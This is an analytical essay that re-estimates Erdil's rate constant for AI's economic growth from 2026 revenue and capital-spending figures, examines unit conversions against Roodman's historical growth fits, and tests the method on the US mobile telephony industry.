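Gartner (2026) still publishes a figure for AI software, estimating $283 billion for 2025 and forecasting $453 billion for 2026. Tortoise's investment series has no direct successor. The closest substitute is Gartner's AI infrastructure category, at $976 billion for 2025 and $1,432 billion for 2026. This category includes equipment for running AI as well as for improving it.

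Erdil paired investment in 2021 with the revenue gain from 2021 to 2022, so investment came first. Doing the same for 2026 takes these steps:

- The gain in software revenue is $170 billion. The IMF (2025) projected GWP of $123.6 trillion for 2026, so dx/dt is 1.38×10⁻³.
- Infrastructure spending in 2025 was 7.9×10⁻³ of that GWP, and raising this to the power 1.5 gives 7.0×10⁻⁴.
- Dividing the first result by the second gives r ≈ 2.0.

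Using 2026's infrastructure spending instead lowers r to 1.1.

Gartner's software figure has grown more than fivefold in four years. Some of that growth may come from counting more products as AI, since software companies now put AI features into almost everything they sell. Gartner's figures for AI models, however, look too low. In May it forecast worldwide spending of $32.6 billion on them in 2026, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, earned slightly more than that by the end of September. Gartner may count part of Anthropic's sales in another category.

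### Repeating it with OpenAI and Anthropic

The two companies' revenue is closer to what Erdil wanted, because they sell frontier models directly. Capital spending, or capex, by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft can stand in for investment, because these four build much of the computing capacity that AI developers use. Adding the developers' own computing bills would count some of the same money twice.

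The inputs vary in quality:

| Input | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $0.39 billion (2024), $4.59 billion (2025), $16.3 billion (first half of 2026) | Company filing |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Company statement reported by the press |
| OpenAI's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI's revenue in earlier quarters | About $3.4 billion (third quarter of 2025), $6.7 billion (second quarter of 2026) | Calculated from growth rates given by the same source |
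| OpenAI's annualised revenue, September and November 2026 | About $50 billion | Run rate reported by the press |
| Capex of the four companies | $251 billion (2024), $416 billion (2025) | Totals from company reports |
| Capex of the four companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company guidance; they had spent over $515 billion by September |
| GWP | $117.2 trillion (2025), $123.6 trillion (2026) | IMF projections from October 2025 |

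Anthropic's figures, which record sales over a completed period, are the firmest. They come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, as summarised in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge*.

OpenAI has published nothing comparable. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story, relies on one anonymous person, who said that revenue had risen nearly 50% in a quarter, to $10 billion, and nearly threefold in a year. OpenAI declined to comment. The quarterly growth implies second-quarter revenue of about $6.7 billion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives an operating loss of $10.1 billion and an adjusted margin of −150% for that quarter, which together imply about the same revenue.

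A run rate scales the latest month's or quarter's revenue up to a full year, so for a growing company it exceeds what the company earned over the past twelve months. Run rates can also be badly wrong. In late September, Mills's Axios report *Scoop* (2026) cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. If we use the previous year's investment, adding that $20 billion difference to the 2026 revenue gain would raise r by 0.8.

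Revenue figures for 2025 and 2026 are incomplete, so the calculation needs some assumptions. Multiplying OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by four gives about $13.5 billion for 2025. If its revenue tripled that year, as it did over the following year, the gain was $9 billion. Anthropic added $4.2 billion, which would bring the combined gain to about $13 billion.

OpenAI's total for 2026 is roughly $34 billion if it earned $5 billion in the first quarter and its run rate of $50 billion held through the fourth. Anthropic's total would be $50 billion if its sales stopped growing after September and $58 billion if they rose another 47%, as they did between the second and third quarters. The two companies' combined gain is $66 billion to $74 billion under these assumptions. These sums and the values of r in the table below are new calculations from the published figures.

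| Estimate | Revenue gain | r using the previous year's investment | r using the same year's investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, 2022 | $10 billion | 3.2 | – |
| AI software, 2026 | $170 billion | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | $13 billion | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | $66–74 billion | 2.7–3.1 | 1.2–1.3 |

The assumption about OpenAI's growth in 2025 has a limited effect on r. Even if all $13.5 billion had been new revenue, r for that year would be 0.7 when calculated with the same year's investment and 1.5 with the previous year's.

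Lagging investment by a year more than doubles r in both rows for the two companies, because capex rose by about two thirds in 2025 and looks set to rise by three quarters in 2026. The lag is realistic because a data centre brings in no revenue while under construction, and Anthropic says it buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The lagged column also follows Erdil's timing, so it is the one to compare with his 3.2.

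### How much of the money is for improving AI?

Nobody publishes an exact AI share of the four companies' capex. The largest item that clearly isn't AI is Amazon's retail business, which Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* puts at almost $40 billion of the $416 billion in 2025. It describes the rest as overwhelmingly data-centre infrastructure. Excluding retail raises the lagged estimate for 2026 to between 3.2 and 3.5. The retail share seems to have grown since 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion (65%) of the company's $78.7 billion capex in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 72% in 2025.

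Google's data centres run its search engine, YouTube and ordinary cloud services as well as AI, and the company doesn't say how it divides the cost. *Webscale Market Tracker, 2Q25*, a market-research report, puts technical infrastructure at 61% of capex among large internet companies in mid-2025. This percentage doesn't measure AI's share of capex, because computing equipment also serves ordinary websites, and some of the remaining 39% may pay for land and buildings that house AI chips. If AI's share of the four companies' capex were only 61%, r would double.

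Other gaps in the data bias r in different directions. The investment total includes spending by Google, Meta and Microsoft, but the revenue total leaves out what they earn from their own AI products, which makes r too low. The investment total also omits researchers' salaries and smaller companies' capex, which makes r too high. In addition, Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian news report, Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some such sales.

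Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what AI can do. OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively, and Anthropic says that a task costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. If customers bought the same number of tasks after such a cut, revenue would fall even though the technology had improved. Revenue can rise without any improvement in the technology if more companies start using AI.

The word "improving" poses a deeper difficulty because Erdil's f should include only spending on training new models, while most capex pays for machines that can either train models or serve customers. Anthropic's filing allows a rough split. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company used at least $5.9 billion of computing for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier. Over the same year, its half-yearly revenue rose from $1.2 billion to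 $16.3 billion.

With Anthropic's figures alone, at annual rates, the formula gives an r of about 260 using 2026 spending and about 2,900 using 2025 spending. Neither number is believable as a rate for AI as a whole. Anthropic depends on chips that other companies designed and on decades of published research, and its own spending includes none of that. Its small size also inflates the result, because a smaller system growing at the same rate has a higher r. Erdil is therefore right to use the whole field in this equation, but r then depends heavily on where we draw the field's boundary.

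### Has r changed since 2022?

Using Erdil's timing, r has fallen from 3.2 to between 2.0 and 3.1, a small drop given how different the industry now looks. The AI software figures help explain this. We can write r as the growth rate of revenue times revenue per dollar invested, divided by the square root of f.

| | Erdil, 2022 | AI software, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of revenue | 20% | 60% |
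| Starting revenue per dollar invested | $0.50 | $0.29 |
| Investment as a share of GWP (f) | 0.1% | 0.79% |
| r | 3.2 | 2.0 |

Investment as a share of GWP rose about eightfold. With B = 0.5 and the same revenue per dollar invested, the equation predicts that growth would become √8, or 2.8, times faster, and it became three times faster. The decline in r comes from revenue falling behind investment. If r had stayed at 3.2, software revenue would have grown by about $274 billion in 2026 instead of the $170 billion that Gartner forecasts.

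This mildly supports the equation, but the support would be stronger if the two columns measured the same things. Infrastructure spending is a much broader category than the investment figures Erdil had, so part of the eightfold rise may come from the change of source.

The estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic is also less stable than its match with 2022 suggests. It more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, mainly because Anthropic's revenue surged, and a rate constant shouldn't move that much in a year. The estimate could easily fall again. Anthropic's revenue grew more than 140% in the second quarter of 2026 but only about 47% in the third, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. If growth slows while 2026 capex enters the lagged calculation for 2027, r will drop sharply.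 Gartner's forecasts also suggest a drop, implying an r of about 1.2 for AI software in 2027.

AI may also have begun to do some of its own research, and Erdil's first equation would then be out of date. Anthropic's research computing, for example, includes running Claude for internal work. As an upper limit, suppose that all AI software revenue already counted as research effort, as it does in his second equation. The software estimate for 2026 would then fall from 2.0 to 1.3.

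## Which units make the two rates comparable?

Roodman's fit to the full historical record gives humanity a rate constant of 1.49×10⁻⁴, and Erdil's calculation gives AI about 3.2. Dividing the second by the first makes AI appear 21,000 times faster. Erdil gets a ratio of about 60 because he uses 0.05 for humanity. He says in his Metaculus essay that this is equivalent to Roodman's figure in different units, but he doesn't show the conversion.

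### The units of r

The left-hand side of the growth equation, dx/dt, is an amount of money per unit of time. On the right, x^(1+B) is money raised to the power 1+B. For the two sides to match, r must have the units

money^(−B) / time

If B is zero, r is an ordinary growth rate, such as 3% a year, and is the same in dollars and yen. If B is 0.5, r is measured per year per square root of a dollar, so its value changes with the currency. Erdil describes r as controlling the dimension of time, which omits this dependence on currency.

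Suppose we switch to a new unit of money worth u old ones. An amount x in old units is X = x/u in new ones. Substituting x = uX into the equation gives

u·dX/dt = r·(uX)^(1+B)

and dividing by u leaves

dX/dt = (r·u^B)·X^(1+B)

Measuring the economy in units u times larger changes the rate constant from r to r·u^B. For example, switching from dollars to thousands of dollars multiplies it by about 32 at B = 0.5, although the economy hasn't changed.

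The same problem arises elsewhere in economics, in a common formula for how labour and capital combine to produce output. *Getting normalization right* (Cantore and Levine, 2012) explains that the values of the formula's "share" parameters depend on the units, even though they look like plain fractions, so nobody can estimate them without stating those units. One solution is to express every quantity relative to a reference point. Deepak Malghan makes a similar reply to critics who object to taking the logarithm of a quantity in dollars per worker, which is that dividing by a reference quantity first turns it into a pure number.

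Erdil does the same when he expresses AI revenue and investment as fractions of GWP. When output is a pure number, r has units of 1/time. Its value still depends on the reference quantity, so r should be calculated with the same one for AI and for humanity.

### Converting Roodman's fit

Roodman measures output in billions of 1990 dollars. Leaving aside his small decay term, his s is therefore the growth rate of an economy that produces $1 billion a year, which is less than he estimates for the whole world in 10,000 BCE. To make the 2019 world economy the unit instead, we set u to 73,640:

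r = 1.49×10⁻⁴ × 73,640^0.518 ≈ 1.49×10⁻⁴ × 332 ≈ 0.049 per year

This matches Erdil's 0.05. We can check it using the blow-up time, which reduces to 1/(B·r) when the economy starts at a size of 1. That is about 39 years here. Counting from 2019 gives 2058, two years before Roodman's median of 2060.

The two-year difference comes from the random shocks in Roodman's model. A 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves output 1% lower, so output on a typical path grows more slowly with shocks than it would without them. This effect lowers s by σ²(B+1)/2, where σ is the size of the shocks. That reduces r from 0.049 to 0.047 and puts the blow-up in 2060, 41 years after 2019.

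Roodman's preferred fit gives a higher r, 0.071. Correcting for shocks lowers it to 0.064 and reproduces that fit's median blow-up year of 2047.

In these units, r is the growth rate at the size of the 2019 economy. Humanity's r of 0.05 means growth of 5% a year, and AI's r of 3.2 means 320% a year if AI put everything it produced into improving itself.

### How the wrong unit makes the gap disappear

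Suppose we measure AI in units of its 2021 revenue, $50 billion. Revenue rises from 1 to 1.2 over the following year, and investment is 2. The rate constant is 0.2/2^1.5, or about 0.07. Humanity, measured in units of its own output, has a rate constant of 0.05 to 0.07, so AI seems no faster.

Both calculations are correct, but a size of 1 means $50 billion for AI and about $100 trillion for humanity. AI's unit is 2,000 times smaller, which lowers its rate constant by a factor of √2,000, or about 45. Multiplying 0.07 by 45 gives the original 3.2.

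It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and overstate how much faster AI is. Erdil's illustration with the economy of 1 CE uses that year's output as its unit, so its human rate constant is only 0.001 per year, and AI would seem 3,200 times faster. In Roodman's series, the 2019 economy was 939 times larger than that of 1 CE. Converting to 2019 output at B = 0.5 therefore multiplies 0.001 by √939, which gives 0.031. The remaining difference from 0.05 is mostly because Roodman's curve has the economy growing slightly faster than 0.1% in 1 CE.

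### Exchange rates and inflation

GWP depends on how we convert different countries' output into dollars. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* reports GWP in dollars adjusted for purchasing power. This method values a haircut in India at roughly what it would cost in the United States, while market exchange rates value it at the few dollars the customer's rupees would buy. Many goods and services are cheaper in poor countries, so adjusting for purchasing power gives a larger total for world output. Erdil's round figure of $100 trillion is close to the total at market rates.

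Suppose the adjusted total is 1.5 times the market total. AI revenue and investment are then each a third smaller as fractions of GWP, and AI's r rises by a factor of √1.5, from 3.2 to 3.9. With a human r of 0.05, the gap increases from 63 to 77. The adjusted total matches Roodman's data better, so Erdil's use of the market total probably understates the gap a little.

Inflation also has a limited effect. If we ignored it and treated Erdil's dollars as Roodman's 1990 dollars, the gap at B = 0.518 would be 62, instead of the 72 we get using fractions of GWP. Because B is about one half, an error in the unit of money changes r by only roughly the square root of that error, so a hundredfold error would change the gap about tenfold.

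An error in output but not investment changes r more. GWP counts value added, which is what a company earns from sales minus what it pays other companies for supplies. AI revenue is sales before that deduction. If half of that revenue went to suppliers outside the AI industry, the yearly gain in AI's value added would be half as large, and r would fall from 3.2 to 1.6.

The unit also grows over time, and the 2026 estimates of AI's r use 2026 GWP. If the world economy grew 3% a year after inflation from 2019 to 2026, it is now 23% larger, and the human value of 0.05 becomes about 0.055 in units of 2026 GWP. Comparisons between estimates of AI's r from different years need the same correction. At that growth rate, the 2026 estimates would be about 7% lower in units of 2021 GWP, so AI's r has fallen slightly more since Erdil's essay than in the unadjusted figures.

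### Why both constants need the same B

Erdil calculates AI's r with B = 0.5, but Roodman's 0.049 comes from a fit with B = 0.518. This difference is small, but it means that the two constants have different units, and their ratio contains a leftover power of money. With Roodman's preferred fit, where B is 0.552, the problem is easier to see:

| Unit of output | AI's r (B = 0.5) | Human r (B = 0.552) | Ratio |
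|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 3.2 | 0.071 | 44 |
| One millionth of world output | 0.0032 | 0.000035 | 91 |

The ratio doubles between the two rows, although both describe the same AI industry and the same human history. It measures how much faster AI would grow at the size we happened to pick as the unit. If the exponents differ, the ratio of growth rates changes as the systems grow, so no single number describes the gap.

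We can make the two rates comparable by recalculating AI's r with the exponent from the human fit. In Erdil's figures, the gain in revenue is 10⁻⁴ of GWP and investment is 10⁻³ of GWP, so r equals 10^(3B−1). The results for Roodman's four fits are new calculations from his published parameters.

| Roodman's fit | B | Human r | AI's r at the same B | Speed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.518 | 0.049 | 3.6 | 72 |
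| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.630 | 0.085 | 7.8 | 92 |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.429 | 0.044 | 1.9 | 44 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.552 | 0.071 | 4.5 | 63 |

Erdil's "~ 2 orders of magnitude" is a fair rounding of his method's result, though the gap is below 100 with every fit. The preferred fit gives a higher human rate than the full series does, but its higher B also raises AI's rate, which offsets much of the effect on the gap.

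### Output or investment?

A more serious mismatch remains after these conversions, because the human constant describes growth per unit of output and the AI constant describes growth per unit of investment. Roodman's equation relates growth to everything the world produces, and his s already reflects that people consume much of that output and reinvest only some of it. Erdil's first equation relates AI's growth to investment alone.

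We can convert between them with the reinvestment share q, the fraction of output that goes into producing further growth. If r is the constant per unit of investment, then

dx/dt = r·(q·x)^(1+B) = r·q^(1+B)·x^(1+B)

The constant per unit of output, or effective rate, is r·q^(1+B). Going the other way, we divide by q^(1+B).

Roodman's illustrative model of the economy sets investment in physical capital at a quarter of world output, based on World Bank data. At B = 0.5, converting humanity's rate from output to investment means dividing it by 0.25^1.5, or one eighth. The 0.05 per unit of output becomes 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 per unit of investment, so AI's 3.2 is eight times humanity's rate rather than 64 times.

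Neither Erdil nor Roodman makes this calculation, and its result depends heavily on what we count as reinvestment. The next table uses the spending shares in Roodman's illustrative model, with a human rate of 0.05 per unit of output and B = 0.5.

| What counts as reinvestment | Share of output (q) | Human r per unit invested | Speed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All output | 100% | 0.05 | 63 |
| Physical capital, research, education, and health and nutrition | 51.5% | 0.14 | 23 |
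| Physical capital | 25% | 0.4 | 8 |
| Research and education | 6.5% | 3.0 | 1 |
| Research | 2.5% | 12.6 | 0.25 |

In the last row, humanity is four times faster than AI. That comparison attributes all economic growth to research, including growth that came from more workers and machines, so it greatly overstates what a dollar of research achieves. But Erdil's $100 billion is also a narrow measure of investment, which inflates AI's constant in the same way.

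The investment Erdil counts pays for both equipment and research. Adding research to physical capital gives a q of 27.5% and a gap of about 9, so a gap of 8 or 9 seems to match the present-day economy best.

It is less clear that a modern share should be used with a rate constant fitted to twelve thousand years or more of history. Roodman suggests two explanations for his low s. People living near subsistence may have invested little in knowledge, or their investment may have achieved little. His data can't separate these explanations, because fitting the equation determines only the product r·q^(1+B). It is also hard to say what counts as consumption in a society of subsistence farmers. Food kept alive the people whose numbers drove growth, so we could reasonably treat almost all output as reinvestment. The gap would then be close to 60 again.

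### Which convention to use

Another way to treat both systems alike is to calculate AI's growth per unit of its own output. In Erdil's figures, AI investment was twice AI revenue, so q was 2. His 3.2 becomes 3.2 × 2^1.5, or about 9, and the gap rises to roughly 180. This is closer to Roodman's method for civilisation, since it relates growth to the size of the system regardless of investment. But q can exceed 1 only while the rest of the economy supplies the extra money. An AI sector as large as the world economy would have no outside investors, so the figure of 9 could not apply at that size.

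The choice between these conventions matters more than any currency conversion. In the table, the 2026 column starts from an AI rate of 2.0 and a human rate of 0.055, and the first row assumes humanity reinvests a quarter of its output.

| Convention | Gap with Erdil's 2022 figures | Gap with AI software in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both per unit of investment | 8 | 4.5 |
| AI per unit of investment, humanity per unit of output (Erdil's) | 63 | 36 |
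| Both per unit of output | 180 | 230 |

The first two gaps have shrunk since 2022 and the third has grown, because AI investment has risen faster than AI revenue.

If the question is whether a dollar improves AI more than it improves the rest of the economy, both constants should be measured per unit of investment. This best matches Erdil's reason for expecting a gap, which was that AI is easier to improve than people. On these figures AI is still ahead, but by a factor of about eight.

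The effective rate r·q^(1+B) is the right one for forecasting how fast AI would grow, with q set to the share of output that people would devote to improving AI. Erdil thinks this share could not be much more than 10% to 20% of gross world product, because trying to spend more would push up the prices of chips and other inputs. Those shares give effective rates of 0.10 and 0.28, only two to six times the human rate of 0.05.

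Erdil's gap of about 60 is valid as a forecast only if AI reinvests everything it produces while humanity keeps consuming as much as it always has. Full reinvestment may be possible for a small AI sector whose owners are willing to wait for their profits, but it is much harder to imagine for a whole economy, where people still want food, housing and medical care.

Erdil allows for limited reinvestment in his forecasts by multiplying AI's starting size by q, the share of output reinvested, and leaving r unchanged. This limits spending only at the start, and everything AI adds afterwards goes back into improving it. If people instead kept consuming the rest of each year's output, the resources going into AI would be q·x, and their growth would be slower by a further factor of q. With q at 10%, growth would be ten times slower for the same r and starting size.

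### Checking a comparison

Anyone calculating a speed gap can catch most of these errors with a few checks:

- **Time and output:** Measure both systems per year and in the same unit of output, such as world output in a stated year.
- **Exponent:** Use one value of B for both, and recalculate both constants whenever it changes.
- **Investment:** Say whether each constant is per unit of output or per unit of investment, and which spending counts.
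- **A test:** Repeat the calculation with a unit of money a million times smaller. Both constants will change, but their ratio should not.

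## How far does the gap depend on the assumptions behind it?

Erdil borrowed his B of 0.5 from human history. With his inputs, AI's rate constant at any other value of B is

r = 10^(3B−1)

Every increase of 0.33 in B multiplies AI's rate by ten. The human rate depends much less on B, so the table uses 0.05 for 2022 and 0.055 for 2026 at every value of B. All the gaps are new calculations. The last column uses the 2026 figures for AI software and infrastructure.

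| B | AI's r with Erdil's figures | Speed gap, 2022 | Speed gap, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 16 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 63 | 36 |
| 0.7 | 12.6 | 250 | 94 |
| 1 | 100 | 2,000 | 400 |

The 2022 gap is 2 × 1000^B. The 2 comes from Erdil's data, and the factor of 1000^B comes from projecting AI investment from a thousandth of GWP to all of it. A dollar invested in AI adds ten cents of yearly revenue if B is zero, however much everyone else spends, but $3.16 if B is 0.5 and spending reaches all of GWP. Nobody has observed that thirtyfold improvement, since even in 2026 AI infrastructure spending is only about 1.2% of GWP.

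Without increasing returns, AI is about twice as fast as humanity, but only if we compare AI's growth per dollar invested with humanity's growth per dollar of output. An economy that invests a quarter of its output and grows 5% a year gets 20 cents of extra yearly output from each dollar invested, twice what Erdil's AI industry got.

The exponent matters less in 2026 than in 2022 because AI investment is closer to the size we project it to reach. The gap varies about thirtyfold between B = 0 and B = 0.7, down from 126-fold in 2022. This range will keep narrowing if AI's share of the economy keeps rising.

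Roodman's four fits give gaps between 44 and 92, but this range understates the uncertainty because all four use much the same data and assume the same curve. Garfinkel's rough range for population growth before 1700 is a B between −0.2 and 0.5, which would put the gap between one half and 63.

### Can AI supply its own exponent?

A few years of data are not enough to determine the exponent B. Between Erdil's calculation and the 2026 figures for AI software, investment rose about eightfold as a share of GWP, and the revenue gained per dollar invested rose from 10 cents to 17. If r stayed constant, these two points imply a B of about 0.27 and a speed gap of 13. But the investment figures come from different sources. If investment in 2025 was actually lower, so that it had risen just under sixfold, the same revenue gain is 24 cents per dollar and B is 0.5. The same calculation for OpenAI and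 Anthropic between 2025 and 2026 gives a B of about 2.6, which is hard to believe.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) looks for feedback in the research process instead. Its model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing to train an AI model of a given ability. Better algorithms produce better AI models, which help researchers find further improvements. Progress accelerates without extra researchers or computing if a 1% rise in efficiency raises the flow of new improvements by more than 1% (B > 0 in the growth equation).

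Cunningham and colleagues report that the response is well below 1% for traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculate that each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since the launch of coding agents. They call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate and think the feedback is getting stronger.

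This evidence weakens the case for borrowing B = 0.5, but it doesn't show that AI's exponent is negative in Erdil's sense. In his equation, money can buy more chips and researchers, while the 9% and 15% figures hold both fixed. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models earn more revenue, which pays for more computing. That loop could make B positive even if the research loop alone fizzles out, but B would then depend on customers and suppliers as well as the technology.

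### AI beside the economy of 1 CE

We can avoid projecting AI up to the size of the world economy by comparing it with the world economy of 1 CE, which was about as small as AI. A thousandth of 2019's output is $74 billion in 1990 dollars, and Roodman's estimate for 1 CE is $78 billion. With a rate constant of 0.05 and a B of 0.5, an economy of that size grows 0.16% a year, so each dollar of output adds 0.16 cents to the next year's output. Each dollar invested in AI in 2021 was followed a year later by ten cents of extra revenue, which is again about 63 times as much.

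With this version, we can remove the gap's dependence on B by replacing the fitted growth rate with one from the historical estimates. In Roodman's series, output grew about 0.06% a year in the two centuries on either side of 1 CE, which makes the gap about 170. Growth averaged 0.13% in the thousand years before and 0.04% in the thousand years after, giving gaps of roughly 80 and 235. These gaps are new calculations, and the population and income figures behind them are so uncertain that we have little reason to prefer one gap over another.

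We can get a gap of around a hundred without assuming hyperbolic growth. But it is unclear what this gap tells us, because it compares growth under very different conditions. Most people in 1 CE were farmers near subsistence who had to produce almost everything they used. The AI industry of 2021 could order processors from Taiwan, hire people with doctorates, and run its machines on an existing electricity grid.

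### A young industry in a rich economy

AI is therefore one industry in a large economy that supplies most of what AI needs to grow, rather than a separate civilisation a thousandth of the size of ours. Cunningham and colleagues note that as an AI company grows, it can afford more chips and data without pushing up their prices much. This is true of a small buyer in a large market, but would stop being true if AI tried to buy a large part of everything the world produces.

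Every young industry has the same advantage. If Erdil's formula measures something special about AI, it should give a much lower result for an ordinary industry. Mobile telephony is a good test because CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade association, published both revenue and cumulative capital investment for 2001 to 2017.

In 2002, American carriers invested $21.9 billion, and in 2003 their revenue rose by $11.1 billion. Roodman puts GWP in 2003 at $41.2 trillion. The steps are then the same as for AI:

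- The revenue gain was 2.7×10⁻⁴ of GWP.
- Investment was 5.3×10⁻⁴ of GWP, and raising this to the power 1.5 gives 1.2×10⁻⁵.
- Dividing the first by the second gives r ≈ 22 per year.

Erdil's figure for AI was 3.2. The difference is even larger when both figures use the same units, because the world economy was smaller in 2003. In units of 2019 output, the mobile industry's r is about 29, and its speed gap over humanity is almost 600.

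Neither the price basis of GWP nor the choice of country changes the gap much. Roodman's GWP is in 1990 dollars and the industry's figures are not, but a GWP one third larger would raise r by only 15%. Using one country's industry inflates the gap, since the formula gives smaller sectors a higher r. If the worldwide industry was four times as large, with the same ratio of revenue growth to investment, its r would be half as high and the gap would still be nearly 300.

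2003 was not an exceptional year for the industry either. Revenue rose 31% in the year to June 1996, according to CTIA (2009), but only 15% in 2003. The FCC, the American telecoms regulator, reported 35% growth in cumulative capital investment during the same mid-1990s expansion.

The later years are equally strong evidence against a rate constant. The table shows the same calculation for those years, using each year's revenue gain, the previous year's investment and Roodman's GWP. The values of r are new calculations.

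| Year | Change in revenue ($ billion) | Previous year's investment ($ billion) | r at B = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 11.1 | 21.9 | 22 |
| 2005 | 11.4 | 27.9 | 16 |
| 2007 | 13.4 | 24.1 | 25 |
| 2009 | 4.5 | 20.2 | 11 |
| 2013 | 4.2 | 30.1 | 6 |
| 2017 | −9.4 | 26.4 | −18 |

By 2017 the industry's rate constant was negative, although mobile networks were far better than in 2003. Most of the early revenue growth came from people buying their first phone, so the r of 22 measured how fast mobile phones spread through a rich country. In 2003 subscriptions rose 13%, while average monthly revenue per subscription rose only from $51.00 to $51.55. Revenue stopped growing when nearly everyone had a phone.

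This removes most of the support for reading Erdil's 3.2 as the speed at which AI improves itself. The same formula makes mobile telephony hundreds of times faster than civilisation, so it can't be used to tell whether a technology is improving itself or is just popular. Erdil used a much broader measure of investment, so AI's lower figure doesn't show that AI is worse than mobile phones at anything.

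Unlike a mobile phone network, AGI could in principle design its own equipment and staff its own laboratories, which would make the industry less dependent on the rest of the economy. The industry might then keep growing well past the size at which phones ran out of customers. This is a good reason to take the possibility of rapid growth seriously, but it is based on what AGI would be able to do, rather than on revenue. The AI industry still buys its equipment and research labour from outside, so we can't use its revenue to predict how fast it would grow once it supplied them itself.

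### Revenue as a measure of improvement

The mobile figures also show that revenue can be a poor measure of a technology's growth. Between 2010 and 2017, American wireless data traffic rose fortyfold, while revenue rose 12%. In the decade from June 1988, the number of subscribers grew 38-fold but revenue grew only 19-fold, because falling prices cut the average monthly bill from $95 to about $40.

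AI prices have fallen much faster. According to *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has fallen tenfold a year on average since 2022. If the price of all AI software had fallen tenfold between Erdil's two years, the software sold for $60 billion in 2022 would have cost $600 billion at 2021 prices. The yearly gain would then be $550 billion instead of $10 billion, and r would be about 170. This is an extreme case, since most of the software in those sales figures was not a language model with rapidly falling prices.

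Users also get more value from AI than they pay for. Economists call the difference consumer surplus, and they can estimate it by asking people how much they would accept to give up a product for a month. The economist Avinash Collis multiplied an average answer of $98 by 82.3 million American users and twelve months to get $97 billion for 2024. He puts American revenue from AI tools at about $7 billion, so users received around 93% of the combined value.

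Adopters' valuations varied widely around the average. Nearly 28% of those in his survey would not give up the tools for $150 a month, while 44% would give them up for $1. A small group of enthusiasts therefore accounts for much of the $97 billion.

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI estimates that the American surplus had reached $172 billion a year by early 2026, up from $112 billion twelve months before. It says most of the tools remain free or nearly free. *What is generative AI worth?*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, finds that the value people placed on the tools fell slightly between March and July 2026, so the more recent growth has come from new users.

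Counting this surplus as AI output would add its $60 billion increase to the 2026 gain in software revenue, raising r from 2.0 to 2.7. But GWP also leaves out consumer surplus, and Roodman's series probably misses much of the benefit of past inventions. The economist William Nordhaus argued that standard statistics grossly underestimate growth because they don't fully capture better and more varied products. Brad DeLong accepted this and added an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to his historical series. Roodman left the adjustment out because products also improved between 800 and 1800 and he couldn't measure by how much.

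DeLong's correction adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to human growth over those two centuries. AI's falling prices suggest a much larger correction for AI, so revenue probably understates how much faster AI has been improving. But revenue has an advantage over user satisfaction for Erdil's equation, because an AI company can use it to buy more chips.

Customers also take time to adopt existing AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says many enterprises are struggling to use AI successfully. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas first found that gains in individual studies had not reached the national productivity statistics, and reported signs of them there only in a March 2026 update. Such delays initially make revenue lag behind what the models can do. Later, revenue can keep rising for years as customers catch up, even if the models stop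 improving.

The capabilities that customers pay for may also differ from those that speed up research. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while economic output does not. AI could then be improving itself quickly while sales remain low, or selling well while contributing little to the development of its successor.

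### Does investment cause revenue?

Erdil's first equation treats spending as the cause of growth in AI output. But investors spend money on AI because they expect it to earn more later. *Power Couple?* (2026), a paper on AI growth and renewable energy, treats total AI investment as an indicator of the market investors expect. On that reading, expected revenue determines investment, and the ratio between the two partly reflects how optimistic investors are.

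Investors' optimism can change quickly even when the technology doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report* describes investments of hundreds of billions of dollars as a bet on uncertain returns, and warns that companies may cut them sharply if the revenue doesn't arrive. If excitement had led investors to double their spending in 2021 without changing the next year's revenue, AI's r would have fallen from 3.2 to 1.1, even though AI had improved just as fast.

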